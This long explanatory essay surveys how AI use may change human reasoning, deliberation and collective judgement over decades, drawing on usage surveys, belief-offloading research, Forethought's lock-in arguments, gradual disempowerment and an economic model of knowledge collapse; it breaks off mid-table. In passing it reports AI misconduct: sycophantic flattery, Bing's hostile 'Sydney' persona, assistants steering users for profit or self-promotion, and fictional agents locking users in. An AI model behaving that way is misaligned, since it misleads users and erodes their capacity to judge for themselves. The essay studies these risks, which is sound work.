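# How advanced AI may shape human reasoning and deliberation over long periods

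## What counts as a long-run effect on reasoning and deliberation

Since ChatGPT's public release in 2022, people have come to use artificial intelligence (AI) to help them read, write, study, argue and decide. They mostly use large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that are trained on text and can answer and write in ordinary language. The long-run effects of AI on reasoning and deliberation are the changes this use may cause, over decades, in how people think, how they argue with one another and how groups reach judgements. Some of those changes could be improvements. Psychologists, economists, education researchers, political theorists and historians all study parts of the question, but the technology is so new that almost all direct evidence covers minutes to months. Any claim about decades therefore rests partly on inference from short experiments, formal models and the history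 of older tools.

AI use is already wide and still growing. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, and over 100 million people pay for it, as Mediasat reported in *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) after a December briefing by OpenAI. Google puts its Gemini app at a billion monthly users, and Meta claimed over a billion for Meta AI in autumn 2025, though TVN24, in *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, cautions against comparing monthly counts with a weekly one. Microsoft estimates that 18.8% of the world's working-age population used AI in the second quarter of 2026 (28.8% in the Global North, 16.2% in the Global South), according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). These estimates rely on data from Windows computers and Microsoft's own products; The Straits Times, in *AI use surges globally but rich-poor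 divide widens, Microsoft says*, noted that the previous quarter's edition only partly captured Apple devices and lacked consolidated data for Russia, Iran and China. In the United States, 49% of adults use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and 24% use them daily, while 60% read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 people. Much of the use is routine. On ChatGPT's individual plans in September 2026, practical guidance made up 28.1% of messages, writing 21.4% and requests for information 20.2%, according to OpenAI data in Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data*. Only 8% of US adults had asked a chatbot for information about the 2026 elections, as Van Green found in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026), though this figure may well miss people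 who only read an AI summary when searching for a candidate's name.

### Reasoning, deliberation, collective judgement and epistemics

Suppose a town has to decide whether to close its high street to cars. A resident works out that closing it would send traffic past the school, since the only other road runs there. She is reasoning, which means drawing a conclusion from things she already knows or believes. Deliberation means weighing reasons before judging or deciding, alone or with others. She deliberates when she weighs the danger at the school against the benefit to the shops, and again when she argues the matter with a neighbour at a public meeting. Collective judgement is what the town ends up believing or deciding, together with the process that led to it, which here includes the meeting, the letters in the local paper and the council vote.

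Epistemics is a broader term for how well people or societies find out what is true and form beliefs. For a town debating traffic, it includes whether anyone counted the cars and whether the town would notice if the count was wrong. The town can deliberate at length and courteously and still have poor epistemics if everyone at the meeting trusts the same bad traffic survey.

Groups do some reasoning and deliberation collectively. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an approach by De Liddo and colleagues in which communities have their own memory and attention, keeping track of arguments, evidence and unresolved tensions over time. De Liddo and colleagues think AI could support this and make trade-offs and the path to a decision easier to see. If software gave a town a usable record of its last dispute about the high street, the town's collective judgement might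 improve even if no resident reasoned better than before.

### Four levels of effect

The effect may be limited to one decision, as when the resident asks a chatbot for the case against closure and changes her vote. Over two years, her habits and skills may change too. She may come to consult the chatbot before thinking about a proposal herself, or she may develop the useful habit of asking for the best objection to whatever she favours.

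The way a group argues can also change. Residents start bringing statements drafted by a chatbot, councillors come to expect that polish, and they listen less to a man who has only a story about his own street. What a new generation learns as normal can change too. Children who grow up in the town without ever seeing anyone prepare for a meeting without a chatbot will not experience this as a change, because they have nothing to compare it with.

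A short-run effect is a change that researchers measure during AI use or within days to months of it. A long-run effect is a change in habits, skills, norms or institutions that lasts for years or passes to people who were not originally exposed to the AI. An effect on an institution can outlast the effects on individuals that caused it. For example, a resident's change of mind may fade within a month, but if the council has by then rewritten its rules for public comment because of people like her, the new rules may remain.

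*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes between the immediate value of using AI, the changes that build up in a person through repeated use, and the changes that widespread use brings to professions, social norms and shared knowledge. It criticises developers for training systems largely on ratings and comparisons that record whether a user liked an answer at the time. These carry little information about whether the same exchange strengthens or weakens the user's abilities over the years. This point about measurement is sound even if one doubts the harms the paper lists, which come from a survey of other people's research and, at the level of whole societies, are often informed speculation.

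### How a small effect grows, fades or reverses

Repetition is the simplest route from a small effect to a large one. Let each exposure to an AI add *d* points to some measure, say a person's agreement with a claim on a 100-point scale, and let a share *r* of whatever has built up survive until the next exposure. After one exposure the total is *d*. After two it is *d* + *rd*, after three *d* + *rd* + *r*²*d*, and so on. As long as *r* is below 1 the sum settles at

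*d* / (1 − *r*).

If *d* is 2 points, the long-run level is 4 points when half the effect remains after each interval and 20 points when nine tenths remains. These numbers are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Share surviving (*r*) | After 1 exposure | After 5 | After 20 | Long-run level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 8.2 | 17.6 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 9.8 | 36.4 | 200 |

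An experimenter who stopped after five exposures would find effects of 8.2 points in one case and 9.8 in the other, a difference that noise could easily hide, even though the formula puts the eventual levels a factor of ten apart. The size of an effect in a short trial is therefore a poor guide to its eventual size. The share of the effect that survives between exposures matters at least as much. Persuasion experiments have measured this share for some attitudes, but it may be different for habits or skills. It also depends on the interval, since a person who consults a chatbot every morning forgets less between sessions than someone who does so once a year.

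The formula gives an impossible 200 on a 100-point scale in the last row because it leaves out saturation. If each exposure adds less as the person nears the top of the scale, in proportion to the room left, the long-run level in that row drops from 200 to about 67. The formula also leaves out opposing influences. If friends and newspapers push the other way by 1.5 points for every 2 that the AI adds, the 20 points in the middle row become 5. People may also resist the influence. Someone who notices that a chatbot keeps steering her may discount it, so that *d* shrinks with each exposure or changes sign. Finally, the formula describes one person alone and holds *d* constant, though the AI systems change every few months.

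The same reasoning applies equally to benefits. If *d* is what a student gains from each session with a good AI tutor, a modest gain can build into a large one. Once the sessions stop, the accumulated gain will shrink by the factor *r* in every interval unless something else keeps it up.

People's exposure to AI also changes over time. People who had been on ChatGPT for six months sent about 50% more messages a day and tried twice as many kinds of task, according to OpenAI data in Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Users Are Now Mostly Non-English*. The analysis covered a 0.1% sample of accounts opened between October 2025 and May 2026, so it doesn't cover people's third or fourth year of use. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) distinguishes passing changes in a person's state from lasting changes in how that person forms beliefs. It also discusses Kasirzadeh's concern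 that many small increments could wear down a society's resilience without any single decisive event. Such slow accumulation is hard to distinguish from no accumulation until someone has measured for long enough.

How people adapt to AI can reverse its effects or entrench them. A teacher who finds that homework no longer shows what pupils can do may have them write essays in class, which restores the practice that AI had removed. An employer may instead expect more work, so that employees can no longer do without AI. A feedback loop can also form, in which AI learns from what people write, influences them, and then learns from what they write under that influence. In at least one formal model, such a loop ends in lock-in, a state where one set of beliefs dominates and is very hard to shift.

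Populations also change as younger people replace older ones. In the United States, 66% of adults aged 18 to 29 use chatbots, compared with 23% of those 65 and over (McClain, *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*, 2026). Even if nobody changed their habits, this replacement would raise the national average. But use has risen in every age group, so people are also adopting chatbots in mid-life. The two processes look the same in a national average, but adoption can spread within a few years, while replacement takes decades and is similarly slow to undo.

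Institutions can keep a change in place after the people who made it have lost interest. An exam board that permits AI in coursework, or a court that accepts AI summaries of evidence, shapes how people who come later learn to reason. Institutions can also reverse a change. For example, a town council could require residents to speak without a script.

### Offloading a task and offloading a belief

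Cognitive offloading means giving a mental task to a tool instead of doing it oneself. Saving passwords on a computer is an example. People tend not to remember what they expect to look up later, and if they rely on the tool enough, their ability to do the task unaided may weaken.

In *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) argue that people can offload beliefs as well as tasks. They define belief offloading as using an outside resource, on purpose or not, to form, maintain or revise a belief. This differs from storing a phone number because people act on their beliefs and have to answer for them. An exchange with an AI counts as belief offloading when a person adopts a belief at least partly because of how the system framed, combined or recommended it (uptake), then reasons from it or acts on it (formation), and the belief continues to guide their thinking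 and conduct later and in other settings (integration).

One of their examples is a user who asks an LLM how to raise a problem with a romantic partner. Drafting the message is ordinary cognitive offloading, but the LLM may also call the partner's behaviour inconsiderate. If the user concludes that the partner does not respect them, starts an argument because of it and interprets later events the same way, all three conditions hold. Their other example, a newcomer to Cambridge who asks where to shop, works less well. The newcomer goes to Waitrose, an upmarket grocery chain, keeps going, and gradually becomes, and feels, part of a "posh" set. That is a habit with social consequences, but it is hard to say which proposition the shopper has come to believe.

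The paper distinguishes offloading from delegation, in which a person tells the system to do the research but keeps the decision. Someone who asks for the arguments on both sides of a policy is delegating, while someone who endorses the policy mainly because the AI endorsed it is offloading. The distinction is useful but blurry in practice, because whoever collects the arguments also chooses which to leave out.

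Guingrich and colleagues define the effect by three conditions that must all be met, but then allow that uptake and formation may be enough. They also say that human testimony passes on a belief somebody holds, whereas an AI generates and frames one that the user would not have produced alone, but newspaper columnists also frame beliefs for their readers. Their argument from scale seems stronger. Most users rely on a handful of systems, so one framing can reach millions of people at once. They add that a minority who offload beliefs could shift the views of friends who do not, through ordinary social influence. They leave it to experiments to test whether this happens, how much and in which direction.

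Dependence on a thinking tool is also not a loss in itself. *Position: AI as Part of Self* (2026) argues that writing, numeracy and computing also changed how people think, and that such supports are part of human intelligence. It also argues that LLMs differ from earlier tools, which took over procedures such as long division, because LLMs can take over the integrative reasoning that expertise rests on, in which people combine evidence into a judgement. The paper raises the possibility that if people stopped practising this reasoning, it could become prohibitively hard to regain.

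### Better answers and better reasoning

People can give better answers with an AI's help even if their own reasoning has stayed the same or got worse. The usual way to check for this is to measure unassisted performance, which is how well someone does a task without the AI. For example, a resident might use a chatbot to forecast how closing a street would affect traffic past a school. If her forecasts improve only while she is using the chatbot, the improvement depends on the chatbot. She has learned something if she can later forecast the effect of closing a different street by herself.

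*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) claims that as models get better, people have less incentive to reason through a task. It describes the result as a trade-off in which each user is better able to find information but the group loses some of its collective intelligence. The paper does not measure this trade-off and says it will vary with the person and the use.

Often all that matters is getting a better answer. Few people lose anything of value by looking up a bus timetable or letting software convert ounces to grams. In both cases, the tool is reliable or easy to check, it will be there next time, and the person does not need the skill for anything else. When one of these conditions fails, the person's own reasoning matters too. A pupil, for example, is at school to acquire the skill, and a doctor who reviews an AI's diagnosis needs the judgement that relying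 on the AI may weaken. Denton and colleagues point out this circularity for professional work in general.

In politics, a further reason concerns legitimacy more than skill. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that AI should improve how citizens reason without steering their conclusions. An AI that produced a consensus without people deliberating might secure agreement, but it would skip the civic learning that makes agreement worth having and gives people reason to treat it as binding. If a council adopted a flawless AI plan for the high street without holding a meeting, the shopkeepers who lost out would still have no particular reason to accept it. Few people would object to skipping the meeting if the council were only setting the timing of the traffic lights.

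## Arguments that early effects could last

Some researchers who study the long-term future think that the next few years of AI use could shape human reasoning for a very long time. Forethought, a research organisation that works on the transition to advanced AI, set out the case in a 2026 essay. Its four premises are that people with good judgement are better than others at choosing tools that improve judgement, that AI makes it easy to keep pushing beliefs in one direction, that people and institutions adapt more slowly than AI changes, and that they may make some very large decisions while they are still adapting. If all four are right, later outcomes will depend heavily on the course societies take early on, a pattern known as path dependence.

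Forethought thinks the outcome could be much better or much worse than anything in the past. Nobody has tested the argument as a whole. Errors have always met some resistance because facts contradict them, people distrust sources that misled them, and sources compete with each other. Each premise needs an explanation of why that resistance would fail this time.

### Choosing tools for judgement

In *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (Forethought, 2024), Lukas Finnveden observes that people often choose to learn the truth when the choice is clear enough. He worries that people who reason badly may never face a clear choice, because they can't tell which methods lead towards the truth. Someone who can't tell a careful health website from a careless one will have the same trouble choosing between two chatbots, and may pick the one that makes the next choice harder.

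Forethought describes the Scientific Revolution and the Enlightenment as cases in which good habits of inquiry reinforced themselves. Its examples of bad habits doing the same are cults that cut members off from sceptical relatives, and Scientology, which treats psychiatry's rejection of its claims as evidence of a conspiracy. AI adds new feedback loops. Developers train new models partly on text that earlier models wrote, so both errors and accuracy can carry over. Early systems also shape what users expect, which affects what companies can sell later.

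Some historical evidence suggests that early effects may not last. The Scientific Revolution began in societies whose methods of inquiry were poor by later standards, so poor judgement doesn't always prevent better judgement from developing. Cults have to cut their members off from outside contact because outside facts and friends tend to undo the cult's influence.

A self-reinforcing loop can still fade. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a society's judgement is 10 points better than it would otherwise have been, and that half of this lead wears off each decade. If better judgement leads people to tools that restore 3 points for every 10, the lead falls to 8 after one decade, 6.4 after two, and about 1 after a century. If the tools restore 6 points for every 10, the lead grows to 11, then 12.1, and about 26 after a century. Good judgement reinforces itself in both cases, but the early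 course determines the outcome only when the tools restore more than wears off. Forethought accepts that self-correction will eventually stop these loops, but does not estimate the loops' strength.

The premise is weakest on questions where people can check answers against what happens. Someone who knows no meteorology can still see whose rain forecasts came true, so even a poor judge can pick a good forecaster. Much of ethics and long-range politics has no such track record, so the premise is harder to dismiss there.

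Finnveden also makes an argument about timing that doesn't depend on a loop. People may fund a powerful new method of inquiry while they expect it to confirm their beliefs, then oppose it once it contradicts them. This is a good reason to set up independent evaluators of AI truthfulness before anyone knows whom their reports will embarrass.

### Cheap pushing and slow adaptation

Until now, making a society's epistemics much worse or keeping them good has taken human effort. A government that wants to deceive its public needs helpers, but the more it distorts the truth, the more people oppose it and the fewer will help. People also neglect the work of maintaining good epistemics when things seem to be going well. Forethought argues that automated labour could remove both limits. It also expects unequal access to the best systems to favour abuse, and notes that if most people come to deal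 with the world through AI, whoever can alter those systems can influence them all at once. This could happen without a plot, since a company could train an AI on something like its own profits without fully admitting how that affects the answers.

Cheap labour is just as available to people who want to refute a falsehood, so the outcome depends on how much effort it takes to check a claim compared with making it. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* is pessimistic about this balance. It argues that AI will become far more persuasive than people within our lifetimes, and that problems in training make it plausible that such systems won't be reliably truthful. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) adds that new information may outgrow what any individual can verify, so that people come to need AI as an intermediary. People already depend on doctors and encyclopaedias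 in much the same way, but they can usually compare one doctor with another, which gets harder if every second opinion comes through the same AI system.

In the past, people who discovered they had been deceived withdrew their trust and developed new ways to assess truth, while deceivers became subtler as the public became better informed. Forethought argues that both sides adapted at human speed, and that AI may now change conditions faster than that.

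But a society can adapt without each of its members becoming wiser. Most email users never learned to recognise every fraud, because mail providers filtered out most fraudulent messages before anyone read them. Forethought concedes something similar in a footnote. In its pessimistic story, people drift into closed AI bubbles while employers and regulators react too slowly, and this slow adaptation causes the harm. In its hopeful story, people browse with tools that trace where claims come from. Politicians respond with subtler language, but they still can't easily fake a source. That improvement lasts because the technology favours defence, however quickly society adapts. Slow adaptation therefore explains a lasting decline in epistemics better than a lasting improvement.

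Distrust corrects false beliefs less reliably than it seems to. One commenter on Forethought's essay argues that convincing fakes do much of their harm without anyone believing them. People correctly notice that they can't tell what is real and fall back on what their own group believes, so they avoid being fooled by the fake but get no closer to the truth.

### Rival assistants and loyal users

*A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In* (Gooen, 2025) describes how competition might fail to protect users from misleading AI assistants, even though they can switch to better ones. Gooen labels it speculative fiction and assumes that engineers broadly succeed in making AI systems do what people intend.

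In his version of 2028, supporters of Donald Trump's movement use a reasoning agent called DR-MAGA, the far left often uses DR-JUSTICE, and people in the middle often use DR-INTELLECT. Some academics and hedge funds prefer DR-BAYSIAN, which is the most accurate but also slow, expensive and unpleasant to talk to. Users start giving their agents money to bet against one another, and at first DR-BAYSIAN wins. Then all the agents come to agree on precise, near-term facts, where wrong beliefs lose money, and the losing agents develop worldviews in which the remaining bets are invalid, unimportant or impossible to settle. Next the agents compete for uncommitted people, who are easier to persuade than those already loyal to another agent. Eventually most people with significant resources settle permanently on one agent and hand over their resources, and the agents trade with each other on their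 behalf.

In the story, betting improves beliefs about claims that people can soon check, but disagreement moves to claims that no bet can settle. A society could therefore get better at predicting next quarter's inflation while its moral and religious camps became more fixed in their views.

One weakness of Gooen's story as a forecast is that people in it choose assistants by political faction, whereas a few general-purpose systems now serve people of every view. The outcome also depends almost entirely on how much more persuasive an honest system would be, which Gooen leaves open. If accuracy makes an agent even moderately more persuasive, less accurate agents should lose users faster than they can lock them in.

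Early effects could also last for a more ordinary reason, which Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* calls trust lock-in. A mediocre tool arrives early, people use it because others do, and wide use makes it seem trustworthy. Its maker then has a commercial reason to let the tool recommend itself and disparage its rivals. Forethought proposes making such systems open to audit, so that people can settle disputes about which ones deserve trust by inspecting their records. That seems right, though records help only if users care which systems deserve trust.

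### A culture that depends less on people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower process, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small steps, without any AI seizing power. Its chapter on culture is the most directly relevant to reasoning. It defines culture broadly, to include beliefs, practices and values as well as art, and treats each of these as something that spreads by being copied.

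Some ideas, such as recipes and methods of settling disputes, spread because they help the people who hold them. Others spread by exploiting human weaknesses. Until now both kinds have needed people to carry them, which limited the damage, since a belief that ruined a community tended to disappear when that community lost out to others. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove this limit. Once AI systems can write, choose and pass on cultural material, an idea may spread because AI systems handle it easily, whether or not it helps people.

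Kulveit and colleagues give "Sydney" as an early example of a cultural pattern that machines reproduce easily. Sydney was a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and this text entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies then adopted the same personality after a few lines of prompting. But companies now usually adjust their public models to prevent this, and Kulveit and colleagues say the harm was small.

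Kulveit and colleagues see speed as a separate danger. Even if people remained the only audience, AI could produce and test variants of a conspiracy theory or a political story far faster than human authors can. Societies have slowly grown wary of spam, online radicalisation and addictive feeds. Kulveit and colleagues compare this wariness to antibodies, and it might not develop in time against stories that change every week.

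The milder outcome they describe is not obviously bad. They compare it to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have better tools and a wider reach than ever but remain marginal within modern states. Human culture as a whole could likewise flourish while people lost the ability to steer it. In the extreme outcome, culture passes mainly between AI systems and people no longer understand it.

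It is unclear how much the loss of the old limit would matter. The limit was harsh and slow, since it worked through the failure of whole communities and could take generations. Kulveit and colleagues also list other checks, such as education and public criticism. People still decide which AI systems to buy and run, so human approval continues to influence indirectly which ideas spread. For that to end, AI systems would have to control a good deal of money or power, so the cultural argument depends on the economic and political parts of the paper.

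*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises a different objection, that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI while the society around it erodes. Chip factories and data centres need working institutions, so severe enough erosion might slow down the technology that caused it.

### Mechanisms that add up, and institutions that overload

*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) groups the dangers under three mechanisms. AI can persuade and manipulate people, either because someone misuses it or by accident, as when it is sycophantic and flatters or agrees with users even if that makes its answers less accurate. AI also leads people to offload thinking in ways that earlier tools did not, which may weaken their abilities. Feedback loops between people and AI, or among AI systems, can narrow the range of ideas that both draw on.

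Yang and colleagues think these mechanisms probably strengthen one another. Someone who has stopped checking things for themselves is easier to persuade, and what they then post online helps train the next model. Yang and colleagues also believe these feedback loops already make ideas more alike and may later fragment societies. Both would happen if people within each group grew more alike while the groups drifted apart. The compounding is still inferred from separate findings. Measuring offloading in one experiment and persuasion in another doesn't show how large their combined effect would be.

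Institutions can suffer even if no individual reasons any worse. In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a working draft from March 2026, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues treat a government as a system that takes in demands from the public, processes them and reports back. They begin with the AI-generated calls that imitated Joe Biden's voice and reached an estimated 25,000 New Hampshire voters before the January 2024 primary. Influence has become much easier to produce but is still hard to attribute and correct. They call one result "congested bureaucracy", in which agencies receive more submissions than they can read, and another "epistemic flood", in which plausible content is far easier to produce than to verify.

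AI could make it harder for officials to learn what the public wants, even when every comment they receive is honest. Suppose a public consultation verifies everyone's identity, so that each comment comes from a real person who means it. Officials used to treat a long, well-argued letter as a sign that its author knew or cared a lot about the issue. Once most people write with AI, officials can infer little about either from fluency or volume. They may then misjudge what the public wants, and better-behaved AI models wouldn't solve this.

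An agency flooded with letters could question a random sample of residents, whose answers wouldn't depend on how many letters arrived. It could also use AI to sort the letters, though Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn about official decisions that outsiders can't audit. They accept that easier participation may make new kinds of institution possible. A hasty response could make the effect last, because an agency that closes its consultations during the flood may never reopen them.

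### Tools for checking, tracing and forecasting

The premise that good judgement helps people choose good tools equally supports optimism. If small early improvements lead to further ones, AI could leave people far better informed than any earlier generation. Forethought gives two reasons to expect large gains. AI can think through a problem more cheaply and quickly than people can, and it can spread knowledge from specialist communities to where it would be useful.

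Much of the gain could come from the tedious work of checking sources. Almost everything people believe about distant events has reached them through a long chain of retelling. To check a claim, someone has to open the cited study, see whether it supports the claim, and then do the same for that study's own sources. Few readers have the time. The commenter who worried about convincing fakes thinks that such checking is most of the practical work of finding out what is true, and that AI could make it abundant. But the same commenter suspects that getting people to want an accurate picture may be the larger part of the overall task.

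Forethought's *AI tools for collective epistemics* sketches five tools, which are designs rather than finished products. Suppose a reader opens an article claiming that a new drug halves the risk of dementia. Provenance tracing would show where the figure came from and how robust it is. Rhetoric highlighting would flag a sentence that misrepresented the study behind the claim. Reliability tracking would show the author's record on medical claims. Community notes, extended to the whole internet, would add context that a large proportion of readers had found helpful. The fifth tool, "epistemic virtue evals", is a set of rigorous tests for bias, sycophancy and manipulation in AI systems, so that the reader could choose an assistant that had passed them.

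Together these would make honesty the better strategy if readers discovered a false claim within seconds and its author's record suffered. More honest public debate would in turn be easier to check. This would be a helpful version of the kind of feedback loop that worries Forethought.

Forecasting is the most promising area, because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happens. Finnveden suggests using AI to write and resolve large numbers of forecasting questions. Developers could also test long-range forecasts without waiting years, by training a capable model only on old data and asking it about events that have since happened. Governments and companies could use the resulting systems to think through a policy before they adopt it.

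Finnveden also proposes ways to measure whether AI is helping. One compares how well a system persuades people of true things with how well it persuades them of anything. Another tests whether people answer questions on a subject better or worse after discussing related topics with the AI. He would consider laws against paying a developer to make its AI more favourable to the payer, and against AI systems that tell different audiences contradictory things. He is more cautious about banning blatant falsehoods, since a government could use such a law against its opponents.

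The people who most need a tool that warns about manipulative language may be the least likely to switch it on. A widely trusted arbiter of misinformation would also hold enormous influence, and Forethought thinks trust lock-in would do the most damage there. It still favours building such tools early, because some tool will be first anyway. Reliable tools could also add to the loss of incentive to reason that Angjelin Hila's *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* describes. Hila distinguishes knowing the reasons for a claim from merely having it from a reliable source. A society with excellent checking tools could then hold more true beliefs while fewer of its members could tell whether the tools still worked.

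### Where answers are hard to check

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and decision theory, has a more basic objection to the hopeful case. He thinks AI improves fastest where answers are easy to check, which leaves philosophy and long-term strategy behind. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* he compared the problem to image generators, which at the time drew landscapes well but drew hands with six fingers. Hands were hard partly because the training data had few good pictures of them, but anyone can spot a bad hand, and developers can take more photographs. Philosophy also lacks good training data, and nobody can quickly produce more of it or say with confidence when a system has improved.

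He later noted that AI-drawn hands had improved greatly. The improvement fits his argument, since he had called hands a solvable problem, but it does not test the claim about philosophy.

One concrete form of this worry involves a training method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training reinforces whatever led to correct ones. This method produced much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research may be an intermediate training checkpoint*, a blog post that discusses Dai's concern, suggests that the method could narrow a model's range of ideas and discourage it from admitting doubt, because "I don't know" gets no more reward than a wrong answer. The post cites OpenAI's o3 model, which made up answers to 33% of factual questions about people, compared with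 16% for its predecessor. That test didn't cover philosophy, and both models are now old. Researchers also dispute the evidence that this training narrows a model's ideas. The same training helps a model hold a long argument together, which philosophers also need to do.

Forethought largely shares the concern. It asks what distinguishes a conceptual clarification that improves understanding from one that is merely satisfying, and doubts that people can tell the difference at the time. If developers train a model by rewarding answers that people find helpful, the model may learn to give persuasive answers instead. Using an AI to judge the answers wouldn't solve the problem, because the model would learn to favor whatever the judge already believed.

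One commenter on Dai's post objected that people won't hand important questions to an AI they know is bad at philosophy, just as they don't employ AI as mathematicians when they know it is bad at mathematics. He also saw no reason to treat philosophy as more pressing than other things that are hard to evaluate, such as economic policy. Dai replied that societies can probably recover from bad economic policies. He was more afraid that technology would keep advancing faster than wisdom, that groups might lock in their current values to prove their loyalty, and that people would have no defence against bad philosophical arguments from a very persuasive AI.

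The commenter's point holds as long as the incompetence is visible, as it usually is in mathematics. The difficulty in philosophy is that a bad argument can look like a good one, so Dai seems to have the stronger argument here. His objection doesn't apply to provenance tracing or short-range forecasting, but it does suggest that AI could make people much better informed about the world without making them any wiser about what to do.

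### Decisions taken in the meantime

Forethought expects people to face extraordinary choices during the transition to advanced AI, such as whether to give AI systems rights and how to divide up resources beyond the Earth. If a society makes an irreversible decision while it is confused, the decision will last even if the society later reasons better. For example, correcting its reasoning within fifty years would not undo a mistake that became permanent after ten. Finnveden thinks most of the risk of AI taking power from people comes from "unforced errors", and says he would more than halve his estimate of that risk if he expected people to hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the danger.

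However, few political decisions have turned out to be irreversible. Countries amend constitutions and leave treaties. Forethought's examples would be exceptions only if AI became powerful enough, soon enough, to make such choices possible. Someone who doubts this can accept the rest of the argument and still expect a few bad decades rather than a permanent loss.

The philosophers Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), and William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), propose a "long reflection", a period in which humanity, already safe from catastrophe, works out what kind of future is worth having before committing to one. MacAskill accepts that a society would have to firmly protect a few things, such as open debate, to keep everything else open.

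The proposal assumes that people deliberate well, because time alone doesn't correct mistakes. People have to encounter the best objections to their views, recognise them as objections and be free to change course. If everyone debated through an assistant that flattered them, they might reflect for a thousand years and end up only with better defences of what they believed at the start. They couldn't check their conclusions against an outside answer, as a forecaster can check a prediction against the weather. AI could also improve the reflection. Finnveden suggests that it could help people imagine the real consequences of a moral principle, predict which ways of deliberating tend to go wrong and explain why people's moral intuitions differ.

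### Everyone's reasoning or that of a few

Forethought leaves open whether a good outcome requires better reasoning from everyone or only from the people who already think most clearly. The answer affects what is worth building. If a few AI companies and governments make the decisions that matter, good forecasting advice for them could be worth more than a browser tool for a billion readers. Finnveden leans this way, hoping to impress these actors early with what AI advice can do. But he also wants opposition parties to get powerful tools at about the same time as governments do, so that each side can check the other.

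A small group with much better tools than everyone else is a danger in itself, since it could use what it knows to gain money and power and so keep its lead. Forethought suggests that such an elite might see clearly while keeping the public confused, or that its own judgement might decay because its AI systems learn from the same polluted information as everyone else's. Forethought is unsure which is more likely.

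The public's reasoning matters for correcting mistakes even if experts make every important decision. Well-advised ministers still make mistakes, and voters, journalists and courts have to be able to notice them. Finnveden sees a further problem if people delegate most of their thinking to AI. At present, someone with wildly mistaken beliefs tends to lose money or influence, which gives people a reason to keep their beliefs accurate. If AI systems made all the decisions that affected a person's wealth and power, that person could believe almost anything without losing either, and would still be able to vote.

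## Models of AI and the incentive to learn

Learning takes effort, and people make the effort partly because they benefit from what they learn. If AI gives them good advice anyway, they benefit less from learning. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model this problem in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. In their economic model, AI improves everyone's decisions at first but can still leave later generations worse off. In the worst case, which they call knowledge collapse, people stop learning and the general knowledge they share disappears. The working paper came out in February 2026 without peer review. It contains theory but no data, so most of the debate is about whether its assumptions are realistic.

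### Two kinds of knowledge from one effort

A doctor needs both general knowledge, such as how infections spread and what antibiotics do, and context-specific knowledge, such as a patient's symptoms and allergies. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that each makes the other more useful. In their strict version of this assumption, context-specific knowledge is worth nothing by itself, but general knowledge may be worth something, since a competent doctor can offer basic treatment without a full examination.

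When a doctor puzzles over a difficult case, the same effort helps her find out what is wrong with her patient and teaches her a little about the disease that could help other doctors. Her reward comes almost entirely from treating her patient, so the benefit to other doctors doesn't affect how hard she works. Economists call such a benefit an externality. Similarly, a software engineer who tracks down a rare bug gains a working system, but gains very little from explaining the fix on a public forum.

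Now suppose an AI reads the patient's record and tells the doctor what is wrong. The diagnosis replaces the context-specific knowledge that gave her a reason to make an effort to learn, so she makes less effort. She also produces less general knowledge, which the AI in the basic model does not replace. General knowledge goes out of date as new diseases and treatments appear, so a profession that stops adding to it gradually loses it.

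### The effort condition and the stock of knowledge

In each period of the model, a new group of people inherits the shared stock of general knowledge, chooses how hard to study, makes its decisions and leaves. Each person guesses two numbers, a general one that is the same for everybody and a specific one of her own. A guess succeeds if it falls within one unit of the true number.

The model measures knowledge as precision, which is one divided by the variance of whatever uncertainty remains. *G*(*p*) is the chance that a guess with precision *p* succeeds, which is 68% at a precision of 1 and 95% at a precision of 4. *g*(*p*) is how fast that chance rises as precision increases, and it shrinks as precision grows. People choose the effort *e* at which

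Δₓ · *G*(*X*) · λᵢ · *g*(*Y*) = *e*ᵅ⁻¹, where *Y* = 1/σ² + λᵢ · *e* + τₐ.

The left side is what a little more effort would gain, and the right side is what it would cost.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| *e* | Effort each person puts into learning | People choose it |
| *X* | Precision of the shared general knowledge | Changes over time |
| *Y* | Precision of a person's context-specific knowledge | Depends on effort and AI |
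| τₐ | Precision of the AI's advice | 0, 0.1 or 0.5 |
| Δₓ | Extra value of getting both guesses right | 1 |
| λᵢ | Context-specific precision gained per unit of effort | 1 |
| σ² | Variance of the specific number before anyone studies it (prior variance) | 1 |
| α | How steeply the cost of effort rises | 1.2 |
| *P* | General precision the community gains when everyone makes one unit of effort | 2,000 |
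| Σ² | Variance that changes in the world add each period (drift variance) | 0.1 |

*P* is the product of two quantities in the paper: the general knowledge gained per unit of effort (λ_G) and the size of the community that pools what it learns (*I*).

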